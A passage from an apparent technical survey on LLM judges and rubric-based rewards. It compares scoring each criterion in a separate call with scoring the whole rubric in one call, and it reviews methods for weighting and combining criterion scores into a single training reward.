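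Other criteria make sense only once the judge has settled an earlier one. For example, it is unclear how to apply "Describes the side effects accurately" to a summary that never mentions side effects. In a separate thread, the judge might pass the summary because it says nothing false about them, or fail it for leaving them out. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and the user decides in advance whether that reply drops the criterion, earns partial credit or counts as a failure. A developer could also put a criterion in the same thread as the one it depends on.

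In the blog post *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025), Tyler Burleigh considers criteria suitable for separate threads if they measure distinct qualities and the verdict on one would not much help in judging another. Burleigh calls such criteria orthogonal and suggests checking that their scores have low correlation.

The rule is sensible, but correlation is a poor test of it. Good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so accuracy and clarity can correlate even when a judge could assess each alone. If the scores come from a joint call, a high correlation may also come from the halo effect, which would be a reason to split the criteria. Burleigh treats his own six criteria as largely orthogonal without measuring whether they are, though they include both "depth" and "level of detail".

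### Branch-Solve-Merge

Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, gave an early and complete version of the design. Their method compares two answers, A and B, as follows:

1. Branch: the model reads the user's question, but neither answer, and writes a list of criteria with a short description of each. It decides how many are needed.
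2. Solve: for each criterion, a separate call reads the question, both answers and that criterion. It writes an explanation and gives each answer a score, for instance from 1 to 5.
3. Merge: a program adds up the scores, or a further call reads all the separate evaluations and chooses A, B or a tie.
4. Swap: the solve and merge steps run again with B placed before A.
5. Decide: if both orders favour the same answer, that answer wins. Otherwise the verdict is a tie.

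With five criteria and a model doing the merging, steps 2 to 4 take 12 calls.

Saha and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations for which people had compared different chatbots' answers. Their main comparison used LLaMA-2-70B as the judge on the writing questions. The position-bias column gives the share of pairs for which swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

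| Method | Agreement with people | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.43 | 51.7% |
| Direct score for each answer | 0.45 | 30.0% |
| Criteria written first, then solved in one call | 0.43 | 43.0% |
| Self-consistency | 0.52 | 35.7% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.55 | 17.3% |

Naming the criteria made no difference to agreement when a single call handled them all. Judging each criterion separately added 12 points but took several times as many calls. The self-consistency baseline sampled the direct judgement as many times as Branch-Solve-Merge had criteria and took a majority vote, which added 9 points. Separating the criteria therefore added 3 points more than repetition did, though the comparison isn't quite equal because Branch-Solve-Merge also uses calls to write the criteria and merge the results.

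The fall in position bias is larger and harder to attribute to repetition. Part of it may come from scoring, since asking the judge for two scores instead of a preference had already cut the bias from 51.7% to 30.0% without any criteria. Lower position bias probably raises agreement too, because the final rule turns every reversal into a tie, and a tie is wrong whenever people preferred one of the answers.

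The size of the benefit depended on the judge:

| Judge | Agreement, direct | Agreement, Branch-Solve-Merge | Position bias, direct | Position bias, Branch-Solve-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 62.3% | 48.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 17.3% | 17.0% |

GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, improved by 3 points in agreement, and its position bias barely improved. The smallest judge improved by only 2 points in agreement, perhaps because it couldn't judge a single criterion well either. On MT-Bench's science questions, LLaMA-2-70B rose from 0.46 to 0.72, matching GPT-4's direct judgements. However, the baseline was one direct call, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the criteria and how much from the extra computation.

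These results were a good reason to use separate threads in 2023, when a cheap judge reversed half its verdicts after the two answers swapped places. Current judges would need to be tested to see whether they need the same help.

### The same comparison with current judges

Rao and Callison-Burch found little overall difference between the layouts in their September 2026 runs. In each layout, Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek judged 5,003 item-criterion pairs from nine sets.

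Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the 27 differences in accuracy by their confidence intervals. They counted 16 as parity, meaning that the 90% interval lay within 5 points of zero. Another 7 were inconclusive, and in the other 4 the 95% interval excluded zero. The standard for parity is loose, since they chose the 5-point margin after the fact and it is wider than Branch-Solve-Merge's 3-point lead over self-consistency. Still, the differences show no general direction. The whole-rubric call was more accurate in 13 cases, separate calls were more accurate in 11, and the two tied in 3.

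The four clear differences are also evenly divided:

| Judge and items | Separate calls | Whole-rubric call |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemini, learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| Luna, answers to "explain it simply" questions (LFQA) | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| Gemini, assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 54.6% | 50.1% |

Only the two essay results remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both judges matched the essay labels poorly in either layout, mainly because they were too strict. In separate calls, Luna scored the essays 1.28 levels below the human raters on average, and Gemini scored them 0.77 below. With the whole rubric, the gaps shrank to 1.05 and 0.67. Much of the whole rubric's gain could therefore come from more lenient scoring. The labels magnify this effect because almost half of them are averages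 midway between two levels, which the researchers rounded up.

The results for single traits suggest a reason for the mildness. With the whole rubric, Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax, from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary and from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology. These traits overlap, so a clumsy phrase can count against all three. A judge that reads the definitions side by side may be less inclined to penalize the same mistake under each trait. If so, it would be avoiding the double counting described above, though the experiment wasn't designed to detect this. The explanation doesn't cover everything, because Luna's accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6% and DeepSeek became slightly stricter with the whole rubric.

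With the essays excluded, the whole-rubric call changed overall accuracy by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, all small enough to be chance. But across all the items, 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's differed between the layouts. Some of these differences are ordinary variation between runs, and the rest moved verdicts away from the human labels about as often as towards them.

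The study's sets are small, from 25 dialogues to 258 essays, and the eight-day gap between the runs could have hidden or created a difference. The study also measures accuracy on individual criteria, whereas Branch-Solve-Merge is meant to get the overall preference right. Two layouts that are equally accurate on each criterion can still give different overall scores, because the score also depends on whether the errors fall on the same answers.

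### Tests with conflicting criteria and smaller judges

*Multi-Crit* tests separate threads in a more favourable setting. The benchmark has 425 questions about images and 1,425 human preferences on single criteria. On 315 of the questions, the preferred answer changes with the criterion. Xiong and colleagues had four judges compare each pair of answers, first with one criterion per call and then with all the criteria in one call. The table shows the average accuracy on single criteria.

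| Judge | Open-ended, separate | Open-ended, together | Reasoning, separate | Reasoning, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 64.9 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 71.0 |

GPT-4o did clearly better with separate calls, and GPT-5 did slightly better with a joint call. For the other two judges, the better method depended on the type of question.

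The joint call had a more consistent effect on conflicts. One measure takes the pairs of answers on which human preferences conflict and counts how often the judge also preferred different answers on at least two of the conflicting criteria. The joint call lowered this rate in seven of the eight comparisons, including from 66.0% to 38.8% for GPT-4o on open-ended questions. A judge with erratic verdicts would also score well on this measure, so a stricter one counts how often the judge gets both sides of a conflict right, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. With the joint call, GPT-4o's score on the stricter measure fell from 44.9% to 26.4% on the open-ended questions, while GPT-5's rose from 38.5% to 43.5%.

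Carry-over between criteria can make a judge look better than it is. On the open-ended questions, o4-mini judged every criterion of a pair correctly 36.8% of the time in a joint call and 32.8% in separate calls, although its average accuracy was slightly lower in the joint call. This can happen because errors that cluster on the same pairs leave more of the other pairs with no errors.

Two features of *Multi-Crit* favour separate calls. First, it mostly contains pairs in which one answer is better on some criteria and worse on others. Carrying the first verdict over to the other criteria causes errors on these pairs, whereas carrying over a correct verdict causes none when one answer is better on every criterion. Second, the annotators judged one criterion at a time, so the labels come from a procedure much like separate threads.

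*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, as judges of whether answers to medical and scientific questions met yes/no criteria. Judging all the criteria in one call, rather than each in its own call, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Repeated runs also agreed less often in seven. Qwen2.5-3B changed much more than GPT-OSS-20B, passing more criteria that it should have failed. This leniency was strongest for criteria early and in the middle of the list and weakest near the end.

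The study's labels are majority votes among three stronger models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2), so accuracy means agreement with those models, not with people. But the position effect doesn't depend on the labels, because it comes from comparing the small judge's own verdicts. It is difficult to explain unless the surrounding criteria changed those verdicts.

Research on putting several answers in one prompt suggests the same mechanism. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that verdicts depend on which other items share the prompt. Even the majority verdict from fifteen different batches differed from the verdict on the item alone for 8.4 to 17.8% of items. Such differences need not reduce agreement with people, however. In *SEFORA* (2026), a judge that compared 50 pairs of feedback comments per request agreed with human scores about as well as one that compared each pair separately.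 Both studies batched separate items, which are less closely related than criteria for a single answer, so the results may not apply to rubrics.

### Why the older and newer results differ

The most obvious change since 2023 is that the judges are more capable. LLaMA-2-70B gained 12 points from separate criteria and GPT-4 gained 3. In the newer tests, joint calls hurt Qwen2.5-3B more than GPT-OSS-20B, and they hurt GPT-4o but not GPT-5. Stronger models seem largely able to keep several criteria apart within one text, unlike weaker ones. But LLaMA-2-7B gained little from separate criteria, and o4-mini, a capable model, lost more than 5 points on reasoning questions in the joint call.

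Many current judges also reason at length before they reply, so they can consider all the criteria and revise a first impression before committing to any verdict. GPT-4o instead writes its verdict on the first criterion right away and then has to continue from it. This difference could explain the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the two models differ in many other ways.

It may also matter whether the judge compares answers or scores them one at a time. In Branch-Solve-Merge and *Multi-Crit*, the judge compares two answers, so it can pick a winner early and repeat that choice for every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch had the judge score one item at a time against descriptions of each level, so there was no winner to repeat. There also couldn't be any position bias between answers, which is where Branch-Solve-Merge made its greatest improvement. A fair test of this explanation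 would give the same current judges the same conflicting pairs, once as comparisons and once as single answers.

The way human labels are collected can also bias the result. If the raters of the learner essays scored all the traits in one sitting, a general impression may have affected their scores, and a judge that reads the traits together would match those scores better by reproducing some of the same halo effect. *Multi-Crit* had its annotators take the criteria one by one, which favors judges that assess each criterion separately.

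None of the newer comparisons gives the whole-rubric judge the same budget as the judge that scores each criterion separately. The 2023 comparison with self-consistency is still the only one of these experiments that tried to match the number of samples, and it used a judge that few people would now choose.

### Reasoning inside a thread

A judge that assesses each criterion in a separate call usually writes out its reasoning too, but it could return only a verdict. Xiong and colleagues compared judges with and without a reasoning phase, always giving them one criterion per call. They included InternVL3.5, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter version improved from 59.1% to 61.0% on open-ended questions and from 62.0% to 65.9% on reasoning questions. The 38-billion-parameter version fell from 65.4% to 65.1% and from 71.4% to 69.8%.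 A large enough judge often seems to need little reasoning to answer a narrow question about one criterion.

Qwen3-VL, whose reasoning and non-reasoning versions are separate models, showed a similar pattern with larger numbers. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score on reasoning questions from 56.9% to 70.7%. The 32-billion-parameter judge gained 2.5 points on reasoning questions but lost 0.6 points on open-ended ones.

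The order of reasons and verdict also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared a critique followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by a critique, and a verdict alone, again with one criterion per call. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it, which can't happen when the verdict comes first. Compared with the usual order, verdict-first judging accepted more answers that met the criterion but also more that didn't, so it was partly just more lenient. It also gives up the main reason for a chain of thought, which is to let the reasoning determine the verdict.

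### Cost and latency

Separate threads repeat the request and the answer in every call, but the cost rises much less than the number of calls does. In Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, separate threads cost about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, and 1.23 times as much with DeepSeek.

| Judge | Layout | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Separate | 12.1 | 0.87 | $1.84 |
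| Luna | Whole rubric | 3.9 | 0.57 | $1.01 |
| Gemini | Separate | 11.0 | 3.30 | $20.59 |
| Gemini | Whole rubric | 3.7 | 2.33 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek | Separate | 11.2 | 4.25 | $4.18 |
| DeepSeek | Whole rubric | 3.7 | 2.94 | $3.40 |

Both layouts need output for every criterion, and output made up 56 to 79% of the cost of separate calls. The whole-rubric layout cut that output cost by about a third, mostly because the models reasoned less before replying. Luna used about half as many reasoning tokens when it was given the criteria together. Separate threads therefore led to more reasoning per criterion in these runs, but they produced no general gain in accuracy.

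DeepSeek's low ratio is partly due to which companies happened to serve the requests. At DeepSeek's list prices, separate calls would have cost 1.56 times as much. The ratio also rises with the number of criteria in the rubric. For Gemini, it was 1.33 on a set with two criteria per item and 2.47 on one with ten.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of repetition. A provider can store the opening of a prompt and charge less when a later request begins with the same text. *Judged in Company* gives the input cost of such a request as

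$$c_{\text{cache}}\,S + L,$$

where $S$ is the length of the shared text, $L$ the length of the part that changes, and $c_{\text{cache}}$ the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The formula was written for separate items, but it fits separate criteria if the answer belongs to the shared text. Suppose the instructions, request and answer take 2,000 tokens, each of five criteria takes 100, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. Without a cache, five threads cost as much as 10,500 input tokens. With one, they cost 1,500, plus roughly 2,000 for storing the shared text the first time. A whole-rubric call would cost 2,500.

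The saving from caching depends on the order of the prompt, because shared text can be reused only if it comes before the criterion. In the runs by Rao and Callison-Burch, the criterion came before the answer, so Luna's cache could reuse the general instructions but almost never the answer. Even so, caching lowered Luna's ratio from 2.36 to 1.82. Putting the answer before the criterion might lower the cost further, but the effect on the verdicts would need checking.

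Threads have a clearer advantage in speed. They can all run at once, so an answer takes about as long to judge as the slowest thread, plus any merging call. A whole-rubric judge has to write its verdicts one after another. Burleigh measured the difference on answers from MT-Bench, using six criteria, each scored from 1 to 10. Parallel calls cut the median waiting time by about 38%. The speedup was less than sixfold partly because each thread wrote more. Median output rose from 518 to 1,270 tokens per answer, or from about 86 to 212 per criterion, and median input rose from 807 to 2,751 tokens per answer. Burleigh did not measure accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how separate threads affect the quality of the judgments.

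The speed advantage of separate threads shrinks when a developer has thousands of answers to judge. Providers limit how many requests a customer can have in progress, so threads for one answer take up slots that threads for the next could use. A developer who judges the whole rubric in one thread can use the same number of slots to judge different answers in parallel. The times recorded by Rao and Callison-Burch can't show which layout is faster in bulk, because most of the runs with separate threads had two to four times as many requests in progress as the whole-rubric runs.

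When a whole-rubric reply breaks off or is unreadable, the developer also loses every verdict for that answer, but loses only one when a request for a single criterion fails. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed requests in the whole-rubric runs, and nine verdicts to nine failed requests in the separate runs.

A developer who controls the model's software could also keep the criteria separate within a single request. *Judged in Company* recommends an attention mask, which sets the parts of the prompt each token can draw on, so that several items can share a request without affecting one another. A similar mask could let the reasoning for each criterion draw on one shared copy of the answer but not on the reasoning for other criteria. This would keep the threads isolated without making the model process the answer again for each criterion. Ordinary commercial interfaces don't let users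 set such a mask, so most developers still have to choose between separate calls and a shared one.

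## Combining the criterion scores into one reward

Suppose six threads score the two leaflet summaries for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and match the expert's scores of 5, 2 and 3 for summary A and 3, 4 and 4 for summary B. The training algorithm still needs a single reward for each summary, so someone has to decide how much a point of accuracy counts compared with a point of completeness or clarity. That decision can change which summary wins.

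### Sums, weights and vetoes

The simplest rule adds up the scores. If $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $K$ is the number of criteria, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k,$$

and B wins by 11 to 10. This makes a point of clarity worth as much as a point of accuracy, which is hard to defend for a medicine leaflet. Fixed weights $w_k$ let the developer value them differently:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

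If accuracy has a weight of 3 and each other criterion has a weight of 1, A wins 20 to 17, or 4.0 to 3.4 after dividing by the total weight. The division never changes which answer to a request wins, but it keeps rewards comparable between requests whose rubrics have different lengths.

Summary A leads by 2 points on accuracy and trails by 2 on completeness and 1 on clarity. If completeness and clarity each have a weight of 1, A wins whenever accuracy has a weight above 1.5. Two developers with identical threads would therefore train their models to prefer different summaries if one gave accuracy a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 2. The weights can change the winner only when neither answer is better on every criterion, because an answer that is better on all of them wins under any positive weights.

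Some failures are serious enough that nothing else should make up for them. A veto sets a minimum $\tau_k$ for each essential criterion:

$$R = \begin{cases} \sum_k w_k s_k & \text{if } s_k \ge \tau_k \text{ for every essential } k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If accuracy must be at least 4, this rule rejects B. With weights alone, an answer could offset one lost point of accuracy by gaining up to 4 points on each of the other two criteria, so accuracy would need a weight above 8 to prevent this. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe Rubicon, a training system that has over 10,000 criteria and includes vetoes.

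A veto also makes the reward depend heavily on one verdict. If the accuracy thread mistakenly gave B a 4, B would go from being rejected to winning 12 to 10 under equal weights. If every answer to a request fails, they all get 0, and GRPO has no differences to learn from.

Yes/no criteria fit these formulas with scores of 1 and 0. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights for faults. They divide the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights and raise any negative result to 0, so a fault doesn't lower the score of an answer that meets no other criterion. If the developer chooses to drop criteria that the judge can't assess, an answer can score higher than if it had failed them. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with weights of 3 and 2, and the judge passes an answer on the second. The answer scores 0.4 if the judge fails it on the first, but 1 if the first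 is dropped, because the total weight falls to 2.

### Learning the weights

When people can't state their weights, it may still be possible to estimate them from their overall scores. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the unknown weights of 27 yes/no criteria from 1,240 graded answers to four chemistry exam questions, by regressing the total scores on the graders' verdicts for the criteria. The estimated weights were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores. This worked because the graders had evidently added up a fixed number of points for each criterion, which people comparing two chatbot answers rarely do.

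The right weights may also depend on the request. Safety matters more for a question about mixing medicines than for a maths problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that predicts the weights from the prompt. It doesn't use threads. An 8-billion-parameter model reads the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, and a linear layer turns its hidden state into 19 scores for properties such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then uses the model's internal representation of the prompt to set the weights $g_k(x)$:

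$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x) = 1.$$

Here $r'_k$ is the score on property $k$ after a correction for length. The researchers first fitted the 19 scores to existing ratings, then froze that part of the model and trained the weighting network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The weights don't depend on the answer, so the model can't favour one answer by weighting the properties differently for it.

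ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the scalar model it started from. It improved most on harder chat pairs (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), but got slightly worse on easy chat. It is unclear how much the changing weights contributed, because the comparison has no version with fixed weights and ArmoRM also learned from additional data. The changing weights may make the model harder to study. *reward-lens* (2026) traced where in the network a preference between two answers takes shape, and found much more variation from pair to pair in ArmoRM than in a scalar reward model. The paper attributes this to the prompt-dependent weights, though the two models differ in other ways.

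Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network that they fitted to human ratings. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about conversations with an IT help assistant, each in a separate prompt and without written reasoning. Eight questions covered specific qualities such as conciseness and citations, and one asked about the user's overall satisfaction. The system recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each possible answer. From these probabilities, $\mathbf{x}$, the network predicts how a particular person $a$ would rate the conversation:

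$$\mathbf{z}_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)[1;\mathbf{x}]\big), \quad \mathbf{z}_2 = \sigma\big((W_2 + W_2^a)[1;\mathbf{z}_1]\big), \quad \hat{p}_a = \mathrm{softmax}\big((V + V^a)[1;\mathbf{z}_2]\big).$$

All raters share the parameters $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V$, while the parameters marked $a$ are specific to one rater, so the network can learn that a particular rater is strict. The network's final prediction is the mean of the distribution $\hat{p}_a$ over the four possible ratings.

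The network learned from 741 ratings of simulated conversations. The table shows its root mean squared error on 223 real conversations, with satisfaction rated from 1 to 4.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answer to the overall question | 0.901 |
| Always guessing the average rating | 0.82 |
| Network using only the overall question | 0.784 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.422 |

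The first row uses the mean of GPT-3.5's whole probability distribution, which is what the average would approach with more and more samples. Self-consistency on that question therefore couldn't have closed the gap.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Hashemi and colleagues say the network explains about three quarters of the variation in ratings, which is what an error of 0.422 would imply. But its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the ratings, so it would explain at most 12% of the variation if both figures described the same pooled ratings. The network may have gained much of its accuracy by learning how each person uses the scale, which the correlation may leave out. Removing the person-specific parameters raised the error to 0.601.

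A fitted network is also hard to interpret. GPT-3.5's answers about conciseness had almost no correlation with people's answers (0.06), yet removing that question raised the error from 0.422 to 0.532. A question can apparently help the prediction without measuring what it was written to measure. The network also needs human ratings to learn from, and Hashemi and colleagues warn that its accuracy could fall once people write texts to score well. Training a policy against the score would create the same pressure to score well.

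### Letting a model weigh the criteria

A language model can do the weighing instead. In one version of Branch-Solve-Merge, a final call reads the reasoning and verdict $t_k$ from every thread and decides:

$$R = f(x, y, t_1, \dots, t_K).$$

This call can use the reasons as well as the scores. B's 3 for accuracy might reflect a wrong dose or a misspelt brand name, and the sum would be the same either way.

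Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested a shorter route in which one call reads the criteria themselves and gives an overall rating. They had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each with a label: essential, important, optional or pitfall. GPT-4o-mini then scored answers in one of two ways:

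- For the explicit reward, it judged each criterion independently as met or not met. A program combined the verdicts with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria.
- For the implicit reward, it read all the criteria and their labels in one call and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The prompt told it to start with the rating, so it wrote no reasoning first.

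Gunjal and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. They tested the results on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physicians' rubrics, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They report that the implicit reward did best overall. A third-party summary, Papernotes' *rubrics as rewards reinforcement learning beyond verifiable domains*, gives these scores:

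| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| Explicit sum of four general criteria | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Overall rating without criteria | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Explicit sum of prompt-specific criteria | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Implicit rating with prompt-specific criteria | 31.2 | 37.6 |

The exact values may be unreliable, because they imply a 22% improvement on HealthBench from the rating without criteria to the implicit rating, while the paper claims up to 31%.

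The implicit reward's lead over the explicit sum is small. The experiment also can't show that a model weighs criteria better than a formula does, because the two rewards differ in whether the judge sees the criteria together and whether it gives yes/no verdicts or a rating out of 10. A cleaner test would take one set of separate verdicts and combine them once with a formula and once with a model.

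The hand-set weights also have problems, as one of the paper's medical rubrics shows. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The full calculated amount is 780 mEq, but the reference answer is about 150 mEq, to avoid correcting the acidosis too fast. The table shortens the criteria and adds the weights from training.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
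|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation before giving the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
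| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns points. But this pitfall describes a fault, so an answer meets it by leaving the risks out. A safe answer might recommend 150 mEq, explain why and warn of the risks, but show no calculation. A dangerous answer might apply the formula correctly and then recommend all 780 mEq with no warning. If the judge treats the pitfall as its writers intended, the safe answer wins 3.6 points to 2.0. If the judge takes the wording literally, the dangerous answer wins 2.9 to 2.7. A judge that reads the whole rubric could recognise the pitfall as a fault from its label. About 13% of the medical criteria are pitfalls, so this kind of wording could explain part of the explicit reward's lower score.

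The results are more informative about which criteria to use. Four general criteria, covering correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness, did much worse than no criteria. Four equally weighted yes/no verdicts allow only five different rewards, so many of the 16 answers may have tied.

The study also gives fairly good evidence that naming criteria helps, since the implicit reward and the rating without criteria both use one call and the same scale. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained with the plain rating scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing reference answers raised the score to 32.7%, and rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, so most of the gain didn't require a stronger model or an expert's answer. But HealthBench itself uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the test answers,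 which may favour policies trained on rubrics. The gains were smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where answers are either right or wrong.

Other systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues keep an explicit formula but change what goes into it. RLR³ sends each criterion either to a program or to an LLM judge, depending on what the criterion requires, and combines the scores in stages. PAPO rescales each criterion before adding. Without rescaling, the criterion whose scores vary most has the most influence, whatever its nominal weight. If 16 leaflet summaries all score 4 or 5 on accuracy but range from 1 to 5 on clarity, clarity mostly decides the order even under equal weights. Rescaling gives answer $i$ the value

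$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_{ik} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of criterion $k$ among the answers to that request. Chen and colleagues report that PAPO uses this to make training more stable. The risk is that when answers barely differ on a criterion, rescaling also magnifies small errors by the judge.

### Adding a holistic score

A developer can also combine the criterion scores with a holistic score, which may catch something the criteria miss. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, do this in a system called DualJudge. The judge model sets the weights by comparing the importance of two criteria at a time. For the leaflet, it might rate accuracy as 3 times as important as completeness and as clarity, and rate those two as equal.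 If the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ holds these ratios and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ satisfy

$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}.$$

The solution here is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which is the same 3:1:1 weighting as before. The comparisons can also contradict one another. If the judge rated completeness as 3 times as important as clarity, accuracy should be 9 times as important as clarity, yet the judge rated it as only 3 times. A consistency ratio, $CR$, measures such contradictions and equals 0 when there are none. It also determines how much the criteria count in the final score:

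$$S = \alpha\,S_{\text{criteria}} + (1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{holistic}}, \qquad \alpha = e^{-7\,CR}.$$

With no contradictions, $\alpha$ is 1 and the holistic score has no effect. At a ratio of 0.1, the two scores count about equally. Consistency seems a weak basis for trust, because a judge can rank the criteria consistently and still misjudge the answers. Elsewhere the paper describes the method as a simple average, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

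He and colleagues tested four judges on 620 pairs from JudgeBench, using scoring scales of 1 to 10 and 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of correct preferences.

| Judge | Holistic, 1–10 | Combined, 1–10 | Holistic, 1–5 | Combined, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.83 | 76.95 | 71.77 | 78.06 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.81 | 82.10 | 75.00 | 78.87 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.70 | 84.07 | 81.91 | 84.66 |
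| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.38 | 87.19 | 85.73 | 86.95 |

The judges with the lowest holistic scores gained most, and the best judge gained little or nothing. The paper's text reports a small gain for the best judge on the 1–10 scale, but the figures show a small loss. A second version of the method replaces each importance ratio with a range that narrows as the judge reports more confidence. In that version, the criteria account for most of gpt-oss-20b's improvement on the 1–10 scale. It scored 75.35% using the criteria alone and 77.60% after adding the holistic score.

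The comparison leaves out a holistic judge that uses the same amount of computation to score each answer several times. Such a judge might achieve part of the gain just by breaking ties. Whole-number scores often tie, as they do in the paper's worked example, and almost any second score would separate the answers.

### Overlaps, interactions and missing criteria

When criteria overlap, their effective weights differ from the assigned ones. In the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that gives the right dose without the calculation fails both the formula and steps criteria. It loses 1.7 of the 5.3 available points for one omission, which is more than the dose criterion is worth. Splitting a criterion can also change its effective weight. If a developer splits completeness into six checks and leaves accuracy as one, a plain sum gives completeness six times the weight of accuracy.

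ArmoRM's correction for length deals with a similar problem. Most of its 19 scores rise with the length of the answer, so adding them would reward length many times over. The correction subtracts part of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}},$$

with $\lambda_k$ set so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. This can also take away deserved credit, since a longer answer is sometimes more complete. A more general remedy is to give correlated criteria less weight, as in Recursive Rubric Decomposition.

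Criteria can also interact. A weighted sum gives a point of clarity the same value whether or not the summary is accurate, although a clearly written wrong dose may do more harm than a confusing one. To account for this, the developer could multiply the clarity score by the accuracy score divided by 5. A then gets 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 and B gets 3 + 4 + 2.4 = 9.4, so A wins even though the nominal weights are equal. Setting such terms by hand soon becomes impractical, because ten criteria have 45 pairs. The network in *LLM-Rubric* can learn interactions from ratings, and a merging call can take them into account without being trained to do so.

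No formula for combining scores can recover a quality that none of the threads judged. Chen and colleagues' survey cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. Chen and colleagues use the proof to argue against scalar rewards, but it applies equally to rubrics. The proof doesn't show how much a good rubric would miss of what people actually value.

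When Hashemi and colleagues gave their network people's own answers to the eight specific questions, the correlation between its predictions and those people's overall satisfaction rose from 0.35 to 0.72. This suggests that better criterion scores would have helped a great deal, though the eight questions still didn't fully account for satisfaction. Keeping an overall question among the inputs is an easy safeguard, since the network's error rose from 0.422 to 0.554 without it.

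### Choosing between a formula and a model

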